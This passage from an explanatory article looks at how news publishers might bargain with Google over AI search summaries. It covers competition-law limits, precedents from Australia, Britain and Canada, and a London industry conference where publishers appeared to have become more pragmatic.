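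Competition law limits how far such a group can go. Rivals may generally lobby a government together and agree on a technical format. If they agree on a minimum price, or agree not to supply Google until it pays, they risk being treated as a cartel. Yet a joint refusal is the only step publishers could take themselves that might remove a summary from the page. There are good reasons for these limits, since a group that could force Google to pay might also raise prices for a small AI company or exclude newspapers that compete with its members.

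Regulators can approve joint bargaining in advance, as Australia's did in 2021 for a group of regional newspapers negotiating with Google and Facebook. British newspapers already license the copying of press cuttings through a shared company, NLA Media Access, and customers who think its terms are unreasonable can go to a tribunal. A similar licence for AI answers could help small publishers most, since they can't afford their own negotiators. It would need a way to divide the money, which is also a difficulty for the Korean proposals.

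Even when publishers can legally bargain as a group, they can demand too much. A 2023 Canadian law was meant to make big platforms pay for news. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead, and publishers lost the readers who had come from there. Google would find it harder to drop news from search than Meta did from its feeds, but it could show fewer news summaries, which publishers worried about lost visits might welcome.

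### A calmer mood in London

Many publishers seem to have stopped waiting for outside help. WAN-IFRA, the trade association that held the Marseille congress in June, ran its Digital Media Europe conference in London in October. The Polish media consultant Paweł Tabędzki, who attended, wrote in WirtualneMedia.pl's *Media pogodziły się z rzeczywistością* (2026) ("The media have come to terms with reality") that publishers at such events a year or so earlier had often expressed outrage at technology companies, but had since become pragmatic and were changing their strategies instead of looking for someone to blame.

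This is one person's impression of a conference about revenue and growth, where people were likely to talk more about business than grievances. The warning in Seoul came only weeks later. Publishers may also have calmed down because they have given up on getting search traffic back, rather than because they think the loss doesn't matter.

The talks Tabędzki describes were largely about other ways to find readers. Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute said publishers could no longer rely on text alone to build the strong ties with audiences that a subscription business needs, and that they needed video in particular. Liz Wynn, the Guardian's chief supporter officer, said a network of independent creators was one of the most effective ways to reach new people. The Guardian then tries to move them to its app, and from there to newsletters and specialist sections, hoping that some will eventually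 pay.
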